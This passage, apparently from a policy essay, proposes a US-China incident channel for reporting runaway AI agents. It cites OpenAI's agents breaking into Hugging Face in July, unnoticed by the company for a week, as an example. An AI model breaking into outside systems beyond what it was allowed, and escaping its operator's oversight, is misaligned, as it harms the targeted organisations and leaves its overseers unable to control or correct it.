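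The incident channel could be an easy way to start, because neither side would have to reveal its chips or methods. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, China might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick message from Washington saying that a company had lost control of its agents, with enough technical detail to help the bank block them, could prevent a crisis. But OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face attack for a week, so China could well detect such an intrusion before Washington had anything to report.
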